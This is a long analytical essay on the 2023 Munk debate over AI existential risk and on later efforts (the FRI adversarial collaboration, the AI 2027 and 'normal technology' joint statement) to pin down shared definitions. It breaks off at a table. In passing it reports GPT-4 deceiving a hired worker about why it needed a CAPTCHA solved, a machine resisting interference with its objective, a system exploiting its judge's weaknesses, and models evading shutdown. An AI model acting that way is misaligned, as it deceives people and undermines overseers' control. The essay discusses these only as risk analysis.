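- An AI relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't fit ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money.
- Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible gives the order to an AI that obeys its owner.
- Companies, armies and governments that keep people in charge lose to rivals that hand their decisions to AI, until people control nothing and nobody needs them.

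He called losing control the first step towards extinction. Under Griffiths's definition, a permanent loss of control could itself be the catastrophe, even if nobody died. Bengio seems to have used this wider sense on stage when he said existential risk could also mean losing control over our destiny.

Mitchell rejected the motion under both definitions of existential risk, so agreeing on one would not have brought her closer to Tegmark. Griffiths asked her about a world in which AI makes better decisions and people delegate more and more to it, until "everything is decided for us but not by us". She did not believe that this would happen either, because she thought people were a big part of what AI is and saw no evidence that it would soon replace them in every aspect of life. On stage, the opponents of the motion added that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their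 abilities.

The definition might have mattered more to the audience. According to Video Highlight, people cast their first vote on the question "Does AI research and development pose an existential risk?", and Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition only after the rebuttals. Someone later pointed out that killing 1% of humanity would be a catastrophe but might not count as existential. One per cent was about 80 million people, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A voter who thought AI might kill that many people, but do nothing worse, should have voted against the motion under Bostrom's definition but could easily have voted for it under their own.

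The word "poses" caused a similar problem. Mitchell said a genocidal group might use AI, but this would not make AI research itself an existential threat. Tegmark counted such a group among his three dangers. Even if they had agreed to count misuse, they would still have disagreed about how much AI would help such a group. Mitchell told Griffiths that misuse by a bad actor was the only plausible scenario, but she thought terrorists could do terrible things without AI and many layers of society would stand in their way. Tegmark thought AI could do a year's research in hours, including research on a weapon to kill everybody.

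### Five ways of talking past each other

A few days after the debate, Byrnes published a list in *Munk AI debate* of five ways in which he thought the speakers had missed each other's points. He supports the motion, and he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years at more than 10%. He did not want to write only about why LeCun and Mitchell are wrong, though he admits that his post partly does that. These are the five:

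1. Some speakers assumed that people will do the necessary safety work, while others treated that work as the thing still to be secured.
2. They moved from whether AI is a threat to how soon it might be one, or to whether language models would ever become dangerous.
3. They used arguments to make one side seem sensible and the other foolish.
4. They moved from whether the danger exists to what governments should do about it.
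5. They moved to whether the danger deserves attention when AI is already causing other problems.

Byrnes uses fire to explain the first. An outside observer can say that fires hardly ever spread through cities, so they are not much of a problem. The head of the fire department thinks about spreading fires all the time, because the department keeps them from spreading. They agree about fires and fire engines, and both can be right.

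LeCun talked like the observer when he told Griffiths that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe, and that people wouldn't build it if they couldn't build it safely. But he also called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if enlarging them could produce human-level intelligence, which he didn't believe was possible. Bengio told him on stage that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must think there is a problem to solve.

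If the motion had been that AI as capable as people would endanger civilisation without work to make it safe, Bengio would have supported it, and LeCun's own words commit him to it, at least for language models. Byrnes thought that this confusion mattered only a little, but it seems to have mattered more between LeCun and Bengio, because much of LeCun's case was about how engineers would prevent the danger. *Munk Debate on AI*, an October 2025 post by a commentator whose sympathies were the opposite of Byrnes's, reaches a similar conclusion. It defends LeCun's approach and says that he is not against AI safety but wants to pursue it differently, by building and testing systems in small steps.

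The second item on Byrnes's list is about time. The motion had no date and was not limited to any particular kind of AI. Byrnes gives the example of a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, which everybody would call an existential threat. Nobody on stage argued that the chatbots of 2023 were about to end civilisation, and Bengio had told Griffiths that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. Mitchell often answered as if the motion were about the present or the near future. Asked about AI in 500 years, she said that she could not possibly know, so strictly she was undecided about the undated motion she opposed.

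Byrnes also thought that Bengio came close to conceding that nobody needs to worry unless superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. But Bengio said in the interview that he would be worried even if it were 20 years off, because governments had taken decades to do "not much" about climate change. He wanted the work to start whether it was three years away or thirty.

The speakers' choice of words matters less, because it doesn't change what anyone was claiming. Mitchell called her opponents' fears science fiction, and Tegmark told Griffiths that the deniers reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people dismiss the threat of an approaching comet. Byrnes accepts that such tactics probably help win a debate.

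His fourth point explains why so many people argue about the label. They hear "this is a big problem" as "the government must do something drastic". Byrnes thinks AI could well kill everybody, yet he weakly opposed the ban on very large training runs that some people were then proposing. Mitchell thought the risk negligible, yet told Griffiths she was optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI. LeCun accepted that AI products need safety tests and certification. Global News reported that Bengio wanted regulation because people might use the technology maliciously. All four debaters wanted some regulation. They disagreed about a pause, and LeCun and Tegmark also disagreed about whether companies should let anyone download their most powerful models.

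Mitchell opened and closed with the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation and bias. Byrnes answers that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, and that both kinds of harm share some causes, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a trained model. He also says that the argument assumes the motion is false instead of showing it. This last reply defeats the argument as a case against the motion, because a threat can distract people from other problems and still cause extinction. But Mitchell was also talking about policy when she compared restricting AI on the basis of speculation to restricting vaccines on the basis of unfounded fears. That comparison makes sense if the danger is tiny, which she still had to prove.

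The table below separates the claims that the speakers conflated. Their answers come from the interviews and accounts of the debate, but a few are inferred from what a speaker said about a related point.

| Claim | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbots of 2023 could end civilisation by themselves. | Did not claim it | No | No | No |
| Human-level AI could arrive within about 20 years. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
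| Such AI would be very dangerous if nobody made it safe. | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it were a language model | Doubts it |
| A serious danger will remain after the safety work that people are likely to do. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Governments should regulate AI. | Yes | Yes | Yes, for products | Yes |
| Developers should pause the largest training runs. | Yes | Yes | No | No |

On the second and third lines, LeCun is closer to his opponents than to his partner. Karl von Wendt, a novelist who writes about AI risk and supported the motion, wrote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that Bengio and Tegmark thought almost alike, while LeCun and Mitchell disagreed on many topics. LeCun expected people to build human-level AI and keep it under control. Mitchell did not expect them to build it in the foreseeable future, by LeCun's methods or anyone else's. If LeCun is right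 about when human-level AI could arrive, Mitchell's main reason for opposing the motion fails.

### Negligible, but not zero

Tegmark said on stage that he and Bengio were only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent". LeCun answered that it was negligible. *Munk Debate on AI* points out that these claims don't contradict each other. The speakers therefore disagreed about how large the risk is and how large a risk has to be to be called a threat, rather than about the literal motion.

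The debaters gave few numbers. According to von Wendt's post, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt recorded Tegmark's own estimate of the AI risk as above 10%. Nobody seems to have said what period these figures covered. If the asteroid figure is for one year, the chance over a century is about one in a million, and Tegmark's estimate is still 100,000 times larger, a gap too large for any choice of words to remove.

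Von Wendt's post also gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was the probability of *superhuman AI*, not of such AI causing a disaster. He had got it by asking for a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt changed his table.

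The chance of a catastrophe from superhuman AI is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance that it then ends in catastrophe. If the second chance is 10%, a 10–50% chance of building it gives a 1–5% chance of catastrophe. If the second chance is 50%, the result is 5–25%. A reader of the uncorrected table would have thought that Bengio had put the chance of catastrophe as high as 50%, when he had reported other people's guesses about whether superhuman AI would be built.

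### LeCun's design

Even when the speakers count safety work in the same way, LeCun and Bengio still disagree about whether it will succeed. LeCun's confidence rested on his plan for what he called *objective-driven AI*. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece to follow what came before. LeCun's machine would instead look for actions that satisfy its objectives, including safety constraints built in by its engineers. He also wanted to give it hardwired emotions, such as empathy. Engineers would first build a system about as clever as a mouse and check how it behaves, then make it a little more intelligent, checking again at every stage.

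In the 2019 Facebook thread, LeCun had wanted objectives that people could easily correct, and his design answers one objection from that thread by making objectives an explicit part of the machine. But he had also defended himself then by pointing out that hardly any existing system pursued an objective while it ran, and he was now proposing to build systems that do. Russell's coffee robot is a machine of this kind, so the argument that such a machine has reasons to resist interference applies more directly to LeCun's design than to the language models he wanted to replace.

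Byrnes thinks the design would fail and produce human-level AI that follows its own interests with callous disregard for people. He gives his technical reasons in a separate post about LeCun's proposal. Engineers can write a constraint that limits how hard a robot arm may push when a person is near, but nobody knows how to write one for empathy. Engineers would probably have to train part of the machine to recognise kind and unkind actions, and the machine would then look for actions that this part scores highly, including unkind ones it scores highly by mistake. Bengio gave a similar warning in 2019, that a system can learn the weaknesses of its judge. LeCun could answer that engineers would find such mistakes while the system was still as clever as a mouse. Tegmark's reply to that sort of answer was that step-by-step correction works for most technologies, but not for one so powerful that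 there might be no chance to correct its first serious failure.

LeCun described the plan less confidently than he stated his conclusion. He told Griffiths that he had "a potential solution, which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

Byrnes thinks their disagreement over this design is probably the biggest reason he and LeCun differ. He expects that if LeCun accepted the technical objection, some of LeCun's other arguments would fail too. For example, LeCun says that good people will use their powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, which can't happen if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that stays good. LeCun's example was content moderation, where platforms use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. The example favours his argument because a platform's owner can delete whatever it likes,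 whereas a government facing an engineered virus has no such control.

But LeCun has a fallback argument that Byrnes doesn't discuss. If nobody could make AI safe, he said, people would not build it, just as they gave up nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, a 1950s American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Orion is an awkward example, since a 1963 treaty had banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space before the project ended. Also, no company stood to make a fortune from Orion, and Tegmark worried most about commercial pressure. So LeCun might accept everything Byrnes says about the design and still reject the motion, unless somebody also persuaded him that companies would build a machine they could not control.

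### A forecast that falls due in 2028

LeCun made one checkable prediction in the interview. He told Griffiths that his "bet" was that autoregressive language models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time, basing each piece on the ones before it. ChatGPT worked this way in 2023.

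The five years end in June 2028. As of October 2026, the bet looks bad. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell large language models as their leading products, and companies have built much of the software industry's new work around them. Engineers have since given AI, at least in part, the abilities that LeCun said were missing. Models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and they carry out long tasks with other software. But developers achieved this mainly by training language models further rather than replacing them. LeCun hasn't changed his mind. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him as calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

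He used the bet to explain why he was not worried. He agreed with his opponents that language models were inherently unsafe, but he expected people to abandon them soon as a dead end. If language models stay in use and keep improving, his argument depends entirely on the models never reaching human level. If they do reach it, his own statements support his opponents' side of the motion.

The timeline Tegmark cited has not held up either. He told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years, "or maybe even next year", and called the matter very imminent. Nobody had built it by June 2025. The forecasts were other people's, but he used them to argue that there was no time to let companies regulate themselves.

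### Mitchell's confidence

Mitchell saw no good reason to expect superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future, so she thought there was nothing yet to make safe, and her case did not depend on any design. She said that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted similar advances. She also argued that models learning passively from text miss much of what people know about the world, because people learn it as babies by handling things and dealing with others, and never write it down. Tegmark cited failed forecasts in the other direction. He said that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought that mastering language was decades away. Together, these histories show that experts predict AI badly, which gives both sides reason for doubt.

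Mitchell gave Griffiths an example of how hype misleads people. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out, and lied to him about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 could not have hired anybody, because it had no access to the web. A person typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. That matters because "hired" implies that the model acted by itself. But by OpenAI's account, the model did make up the excuse about poor eyesight when the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. The story is weak evidence that GPT-4 could act independently and better evidence that it could deceive when a task called for it.

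Byrnes lists four claims that he would try to persuade her of. One, that a machine can know what people value without caring, belongs to her earlier argument with Russell. The others concern how sure anyone can be:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, neural networks were a backwater, and people boasted about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. If language models are a dead end, as Byrnes also believes, other researchers are already working on causal reasoning, on built-in knowledge of physics and on machines that learn through a body.
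- Thirty years is still part of the foreseeable future. Governments plan for the climate of 2100, and one American military programme has plans that run into the 2080s.
- Something can threaten human existence even if nobody has a tested mathematical model to prove it. Astronomers who saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching would have no such model, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible.

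The first is a fair test, though Mitchell never said she was 99% sure and, by von Wendt's account, refused to give a number. The second may be partly a matter of wording. In 2019 she had put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away, and somebody who means 2070 by "not in the foreseeable future" could agree with Bengio about the date. The disagreement would then be about whether work done now would help. LeCun raised the same question when he said worrying about AI safety now was like asking for safe jet engines in 1930, before anyone had built one. Bengio wanted to start early because he expected governments and researchers to be slow.

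The alien fleet example is a good reply to a demand for quantitative proof, but in it astronomers can already see the ships, and Mitchell thought nobody had seen anything comparable with AI. Bengio's answer on stage is more useful here. When somebody compared the danger to a teapot orbiting between Jupiter and Saturn, which nobody can disprove, he replied that there is no evidence of the teapot, whereas researchers can measure how AI systems improve from year to year. That leaves the two sides arguing about what such measurements imply, which is an empirical question.

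Critics of the motion's supporters also had a point about evidence. Tim Scarfe and David Foster said on MLST, a machine learning podcast, that the panel had largely speculated and that Tegmark had offered no credible account of how AI would cause human extinction. Tegmark had asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that AI was *not* a threat. As he pointed out, it is reasonable to demand such evidence from a company with a new medicine, which has to show regulators that the medicine is safe before selling it. But in a debate over whether a danger exists, the same demand lets the side asserting the danger avoid giving evidence for it. Tegmark moved between these two kinds of argument, which is again Byrnes's fourth confusion.

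### What the audience's votes measured

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt reports that Griffiths called the 92% figure extraordinary. The voting system failed at the closing vote. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, which produced no clear winner, so he called it a draw for the night. Ticket holders received a ballot by email instead.

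The result stood at 61% to 39% when von Wendt wrote his post, but the organisers later published a final count of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the swing as 3% and names Mitchell and LeCun's side as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* had reported a gain of 4%, and a reader of von Wendt's post who found the same figure suspected rounding.

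In June 2023 Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the published vote totals give only the net swing, which was three points. If the same people voted both times, that swing could mean that 3% of them left the motion's side and nobody joined it, or that 36% left and 33% joined, in which case more than two thirds of the audience changed their minds.

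The two groups of voters probably differed, since some ticket holders must have ignored the email. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but half of the sceptics returned the ballot and only 44% of the supporters did. The motion would then get 29.5 votes for every 16.5 against, or 64%. Sceptics who thought they had won, or who felt outnumbered, might well have been a little more eager to reply. A small difference in response rates would therefore explain the whole result, so the result is weak evidence of how persuasive anybody was and even weaker evidence about AI.

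Commentators tried to explain the swing anyway. Von Wendt, who had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, thought that Mitchell's dismissive manner might have made LeCun look like the moderate. He called this highly speculative. Under his post, one reader thought that Mitchell's confidence had helped her. Another found Tegmark's arguments so poor that he regretted the invitation, but he still moved slightly towards Bengio. He also admired LeCun for risking a concrete prediction about language models.

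The votes would be hard to interpret even if the voting system had worked. The "yes" voters could have included both people who feared extinction within ten years and people who thought the risk was not quite zero. Some "no" voters may have shared LeCun's hopes for safe superintelligence, and others may have thought such machines were centuries away.

### On stage and off

The two-hour debate gave the speakers little reason to agree on their terms. The side that gained votes would win, and a speaker who granted that an opponent was right in one sense of a word risked losing them. Byrnes said he was assuming, perhaps naively, that all four were mostly saying what they believed.

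The interviews worked better. Griffiths asked each speaker which of the other side's arguments deserved most credence, and both opponents of the motion made a concession. LeCun named the problem of designing AI to be safe, and called current models intrinsically unsafe while explaining it. Mitchell named the argument about bad actors. Neither Bengio nor Tegmark named an argument against the motion. Tegmark said what made him hopeful, and Bengio talked about regulation. They may have thought the other side had no good argument, but they could still have said which one came closest.

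A public debate makes people commit themselves where others can hold them to it. LeCun attached a date to his bet on language models, and engineers can now try to build his plan for safe AI. The debate also put LeCun and Mitchell on the same side, which made it easier to see how little they agreed on. *Munk Debate on AI* suggested motions that would have divided the speakers more cleanly, such as whether to slow research on AI's capabilities, or whether companies should release their most advanced models openly. It also suggested giving LeCun a partner who shared his view that human-level AI was coming and could be made safe. The four speakers could then have spent the evening on whether his plan would work.

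## Studies and texts in which opponents fixed the definitions together

Two groups of opponents in the debate about AI risk agreed on their terms. In the spring of 2023, 22 forecasters and AI researchers spent eight weeks estimating the probabilities of the same carefully defined events. In 2025, five writers with rival views of AI's future published a joint article on the beliefs they shared.

### One definition for both camps

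The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting and how to improve it. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for concern.

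FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained themselves well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the other side, they wanted people likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

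The organisers chose people whose views were far apart, so the size of the gap between them does not show how experts in general divide. The study could only test whether the gap would remain once they had a shared definition and had talked at length.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion (about 1% of today's) or its population stayed below one million. FRI had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but could not find a workable rule for deciding whether a permanent dystopia had begun.

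In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for 31. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly well. But a reader of the report noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that people will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics themselves thought that many things would have to go wrong for people to die out.

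The median sceptic's forecast of extinction or collapse rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out. Very little of the movement came from one side persuading the other. The two groups answered the same question with the same definition and their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150, so their dispute is about what will happen rather than what the terms mean.

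### Widening the question

The definition might still have exaggerated the dispute by leaving out disasters short of near-extinction. Some sceptics thought AI could kill a great many people but not nearly everybody, since a few would always survive somewhere remote. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. At a participant's suggestion, they then surveyed everyone on a longer list of bad outcomes that AI might cause, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

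| What AI causes | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any outcome on the longer list, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any outcome on the longer list, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

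Measured as a ratio, the gap between the groups shrinks with each wider question. In percentage points, it grows from 20 to 27 when the list of disasters widens but the date stays the same, because the concerned group also expects many disasters short of extinction. The gap in points matters more to a government that wants to know how many deaths to expect, while the ratio is a better measure of how surprised each side would be if the other turned out to be right.

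The two groups are closer on both measures only in the last row, which keeps the definition of harm from the row above and changes the date. The sceptics put a 7.6% chance on the listed outcomes before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the years from 2200 to 3023. The concerned group's figures were 35%, 3% and 1%. The sceptics therefore expect more harm from AI after 2100 than the concerned group, which thinks the matter will be settled by then.

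The sceptics' three figures add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole thousand years is 30%, because the medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole. Suppose one forecaster gives 10%, 10% and 0% for three periods, a second gives 10%, 0% and 10%, and a third gives 0%, 10% and 10%. The median for each period is 10%, and those medians sum to 30%, but each forecaster's total is 20%. Adding the medians in FRI's survey would make the groups look identical, at about 39% each. The 30% is the sounder figure because it comes from the sceptics' median forecast of a 70% chance that none of these things would happen.

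80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, but the sceptics and the concerned group have different disasters in mind. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics. For people misusing AI so badly that average life ratings fall below 4, the medians were 2% and 4% respectively. A combined total can therefore make two people appear to agree when one fears that AI will kill everybody and the other fears a miserable surveillance state.

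A reader of the study estimated that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. He thought AI systems could take permanent control while the economy boomed and a reasonable number of people survived, which the definition would not count. FRI had tried to cover this by asking when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, though three of the 11 sceptics said never. But the question also covers a world that has happily chosen to take AI's advice, so someone could answer 2045 and welcome the change. FRI accepts that its definition of takeover may not match people's idea of a bad future and says it still needs a better one.

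The names of the groups also caused some trouble. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because he thought he was concerned too. Another said that his side regarded a 1% risk as high. Blake also wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". On that view, people with very different forecasts could support the same law.

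### What would change their minds

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They gave the probability of each event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. From these, the staff worked out the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

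The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two people, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, who were the middle pair when they ranked every possible pairing by how much this question would help:

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Risk now | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
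|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two start 22.7 points apart. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, and otherwise it shrinks to about 19. Combining their odds gives a 22% chance that METR finds them, so the weighted average gap is between 21 and 22 points, about one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%.

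Even the best question leaves 95% of the dispute unresolved, and it helps mainly because Yael would worry less if nothing happened. A positive finding would widen the pair's disagreement. In a double crux as usually understood, by contrast, one answer would bring both people to the same opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues note that some people use "crux" for any event that would change somebody's mind a lot, however unlikely it is. They instead multiplied the size of the change by the event's probability. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

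The 5% measures how much the participants *expected* to converge, and confident people expect to keep their views. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. Events that badly surprised one side could change its view much more than the 5% suggests. FRI also didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together.

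Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers (the five included Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah) halved their own estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers think very differently from him, so if they don't convince him now, he has no reason to follow them when they change their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

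### Defined questions that people read differently

Several of the questions were precisely worded but still meant different things to different people. One asked about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing convergent instrumental goals. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal, but the median person on each side would not have changed their forecast after seeing them. A concerned participant wrote that everything depended on who decided what counted as a demonstration, and that this made the forecast "essentially meaningless".

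Another question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference.

Vincent and Stella, both members of the concerned group, interpreted rapid growth differently. Vincent put the risk at 60% if it occurred and 14% if it didn't, because he took it as a sign of very powerful AI. Stella put the risk at 1% if it occurred and 20% if it didn't. The fine print excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took rapid growth to mean that people had learned to control their machines. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in 2021, when it was unclear whether an AI's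 conversion of the solar system counted as economic output.

The time people spent on a question also mattered. One question asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe, if this happened, was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, which was below the group's starting figure. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people presumably imagined machines out of control, while others imagined that the deaths would frighten the world into acting. It's hard to call either answer wrong, and no definition of "incident" would have settled the difference.

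Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would soon die out after surviving for several hundred thousand years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than they are. The shared principle therefore could not settle the dispute. Without the word "extraordinary", the remaining question is which past events resemble the arrival of AI.

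### What FRI has added since

Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the study, published in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration, where the original mentioned "potential and pitfalls". FRI has also surveyed technical and non-technical experts about AI progress, but survey respondents don't work out definitions with one another.

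Most of the short-term questions resolve in 2030. Both sides have already got one earlier forecast wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts were closer but still five years off. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how much accuracy on such forecasts should count in favour of anyone's view of 2100.

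### "Normal technology" and "strong AGI"

The second experiment, which involved no probabilities of disaster and no neutral institute, began with two long texts published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The other text, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), offers an alternative to the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence.

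In everyday speech, calling something normal suggests that it isn't a big deal. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, so their use of the word allows for enormous change. Derek Thompson lists financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to rein in, lost jobs, an early period of dangerous chaos, and arms races among the things that are normal for a new technology by this standard. The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* brought a complaint that the phrase makes people think of smartphones, apps and autocorrect. The complaint seems reasonable, since a reader who knows only the title could easily think Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI overrated and harmless.

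*AI as Normal Technology* divides its claim that AI is normal technology into three parts: a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. It adds that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept the description and reject the prediction, which is more or less what Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen did.

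Several of the writers had already debated one another in pairs. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that most arguments about what it can't do would no longer apply. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they thought a middle ground between the two views was hard to find.

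In July 2025 some members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps met at a two-day workshop organised by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher who belonged to neither camp, then drafted a statement of what they shared, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. It came out that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

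Their most useful step was to define *strong AGI*, a term they say had caused "substantial confusion". They use it to mean something like "humans in the cloud", AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. This is a higher bar than in FRI's study, where "powerful AI" had to beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Both of FRI's groups thought that powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100 (88% and 90%), but some sceptics argued that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. The definition of strong AGI avoids this dispute because it includes those tasks.

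### What the two sides signed

The article has eleven points. These are the main ones:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology. It speeds up research without transforming it, and it spreads through the economy gradually.
- If strong AGI were built and deployed within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology.
- AI will soon match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, yet in 2029 it may still fail at chores such as booking a flight.
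- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence, and today's AI must not control critical systems on its own.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check them, and governments need people who understand the field.
- A rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous.

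Some of these statements are concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean that their view had "failed and/or is no longer useful". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that strong AGI will probably not arrive in 2027, the year in the title of their scenario. They had never claimed that 2027 was more likely than not. Their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 seven months later.

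Other points required much less compromise. The second follows almost directly from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at switching to new tasks would leave workers with nothing to switch to. The article also says that AI will be "(at least) as big a deal as the internet". Both sides can accept this minimum because Narayanan and Kapoor expect something of roughly that size and the others expect something far bigger.

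Some headings also make stronger claims than the text below them. The heading about benchmarks says that they "will likely saturate soon", but the concrete version says only that this is possible by 2027 or 2028. The heading about control says that AIs must not make important decisions, while the text limits this to current AIs. A footnote adds that Kokotajlo and his colleagues might later hand over important responsibilities to an AI that has been rigorously shown to be safe. The signatories also agree that in early 2029 AI will not yet "be able to independently discover new science", but they define neither "independently" nor "new science". Two of them could look at the same machine-written proof of an open conjecture and disagree about whether their prediction had been wrong.

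### What they still dispute

The joint text in Asterisk is frank about the differences that remain:

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
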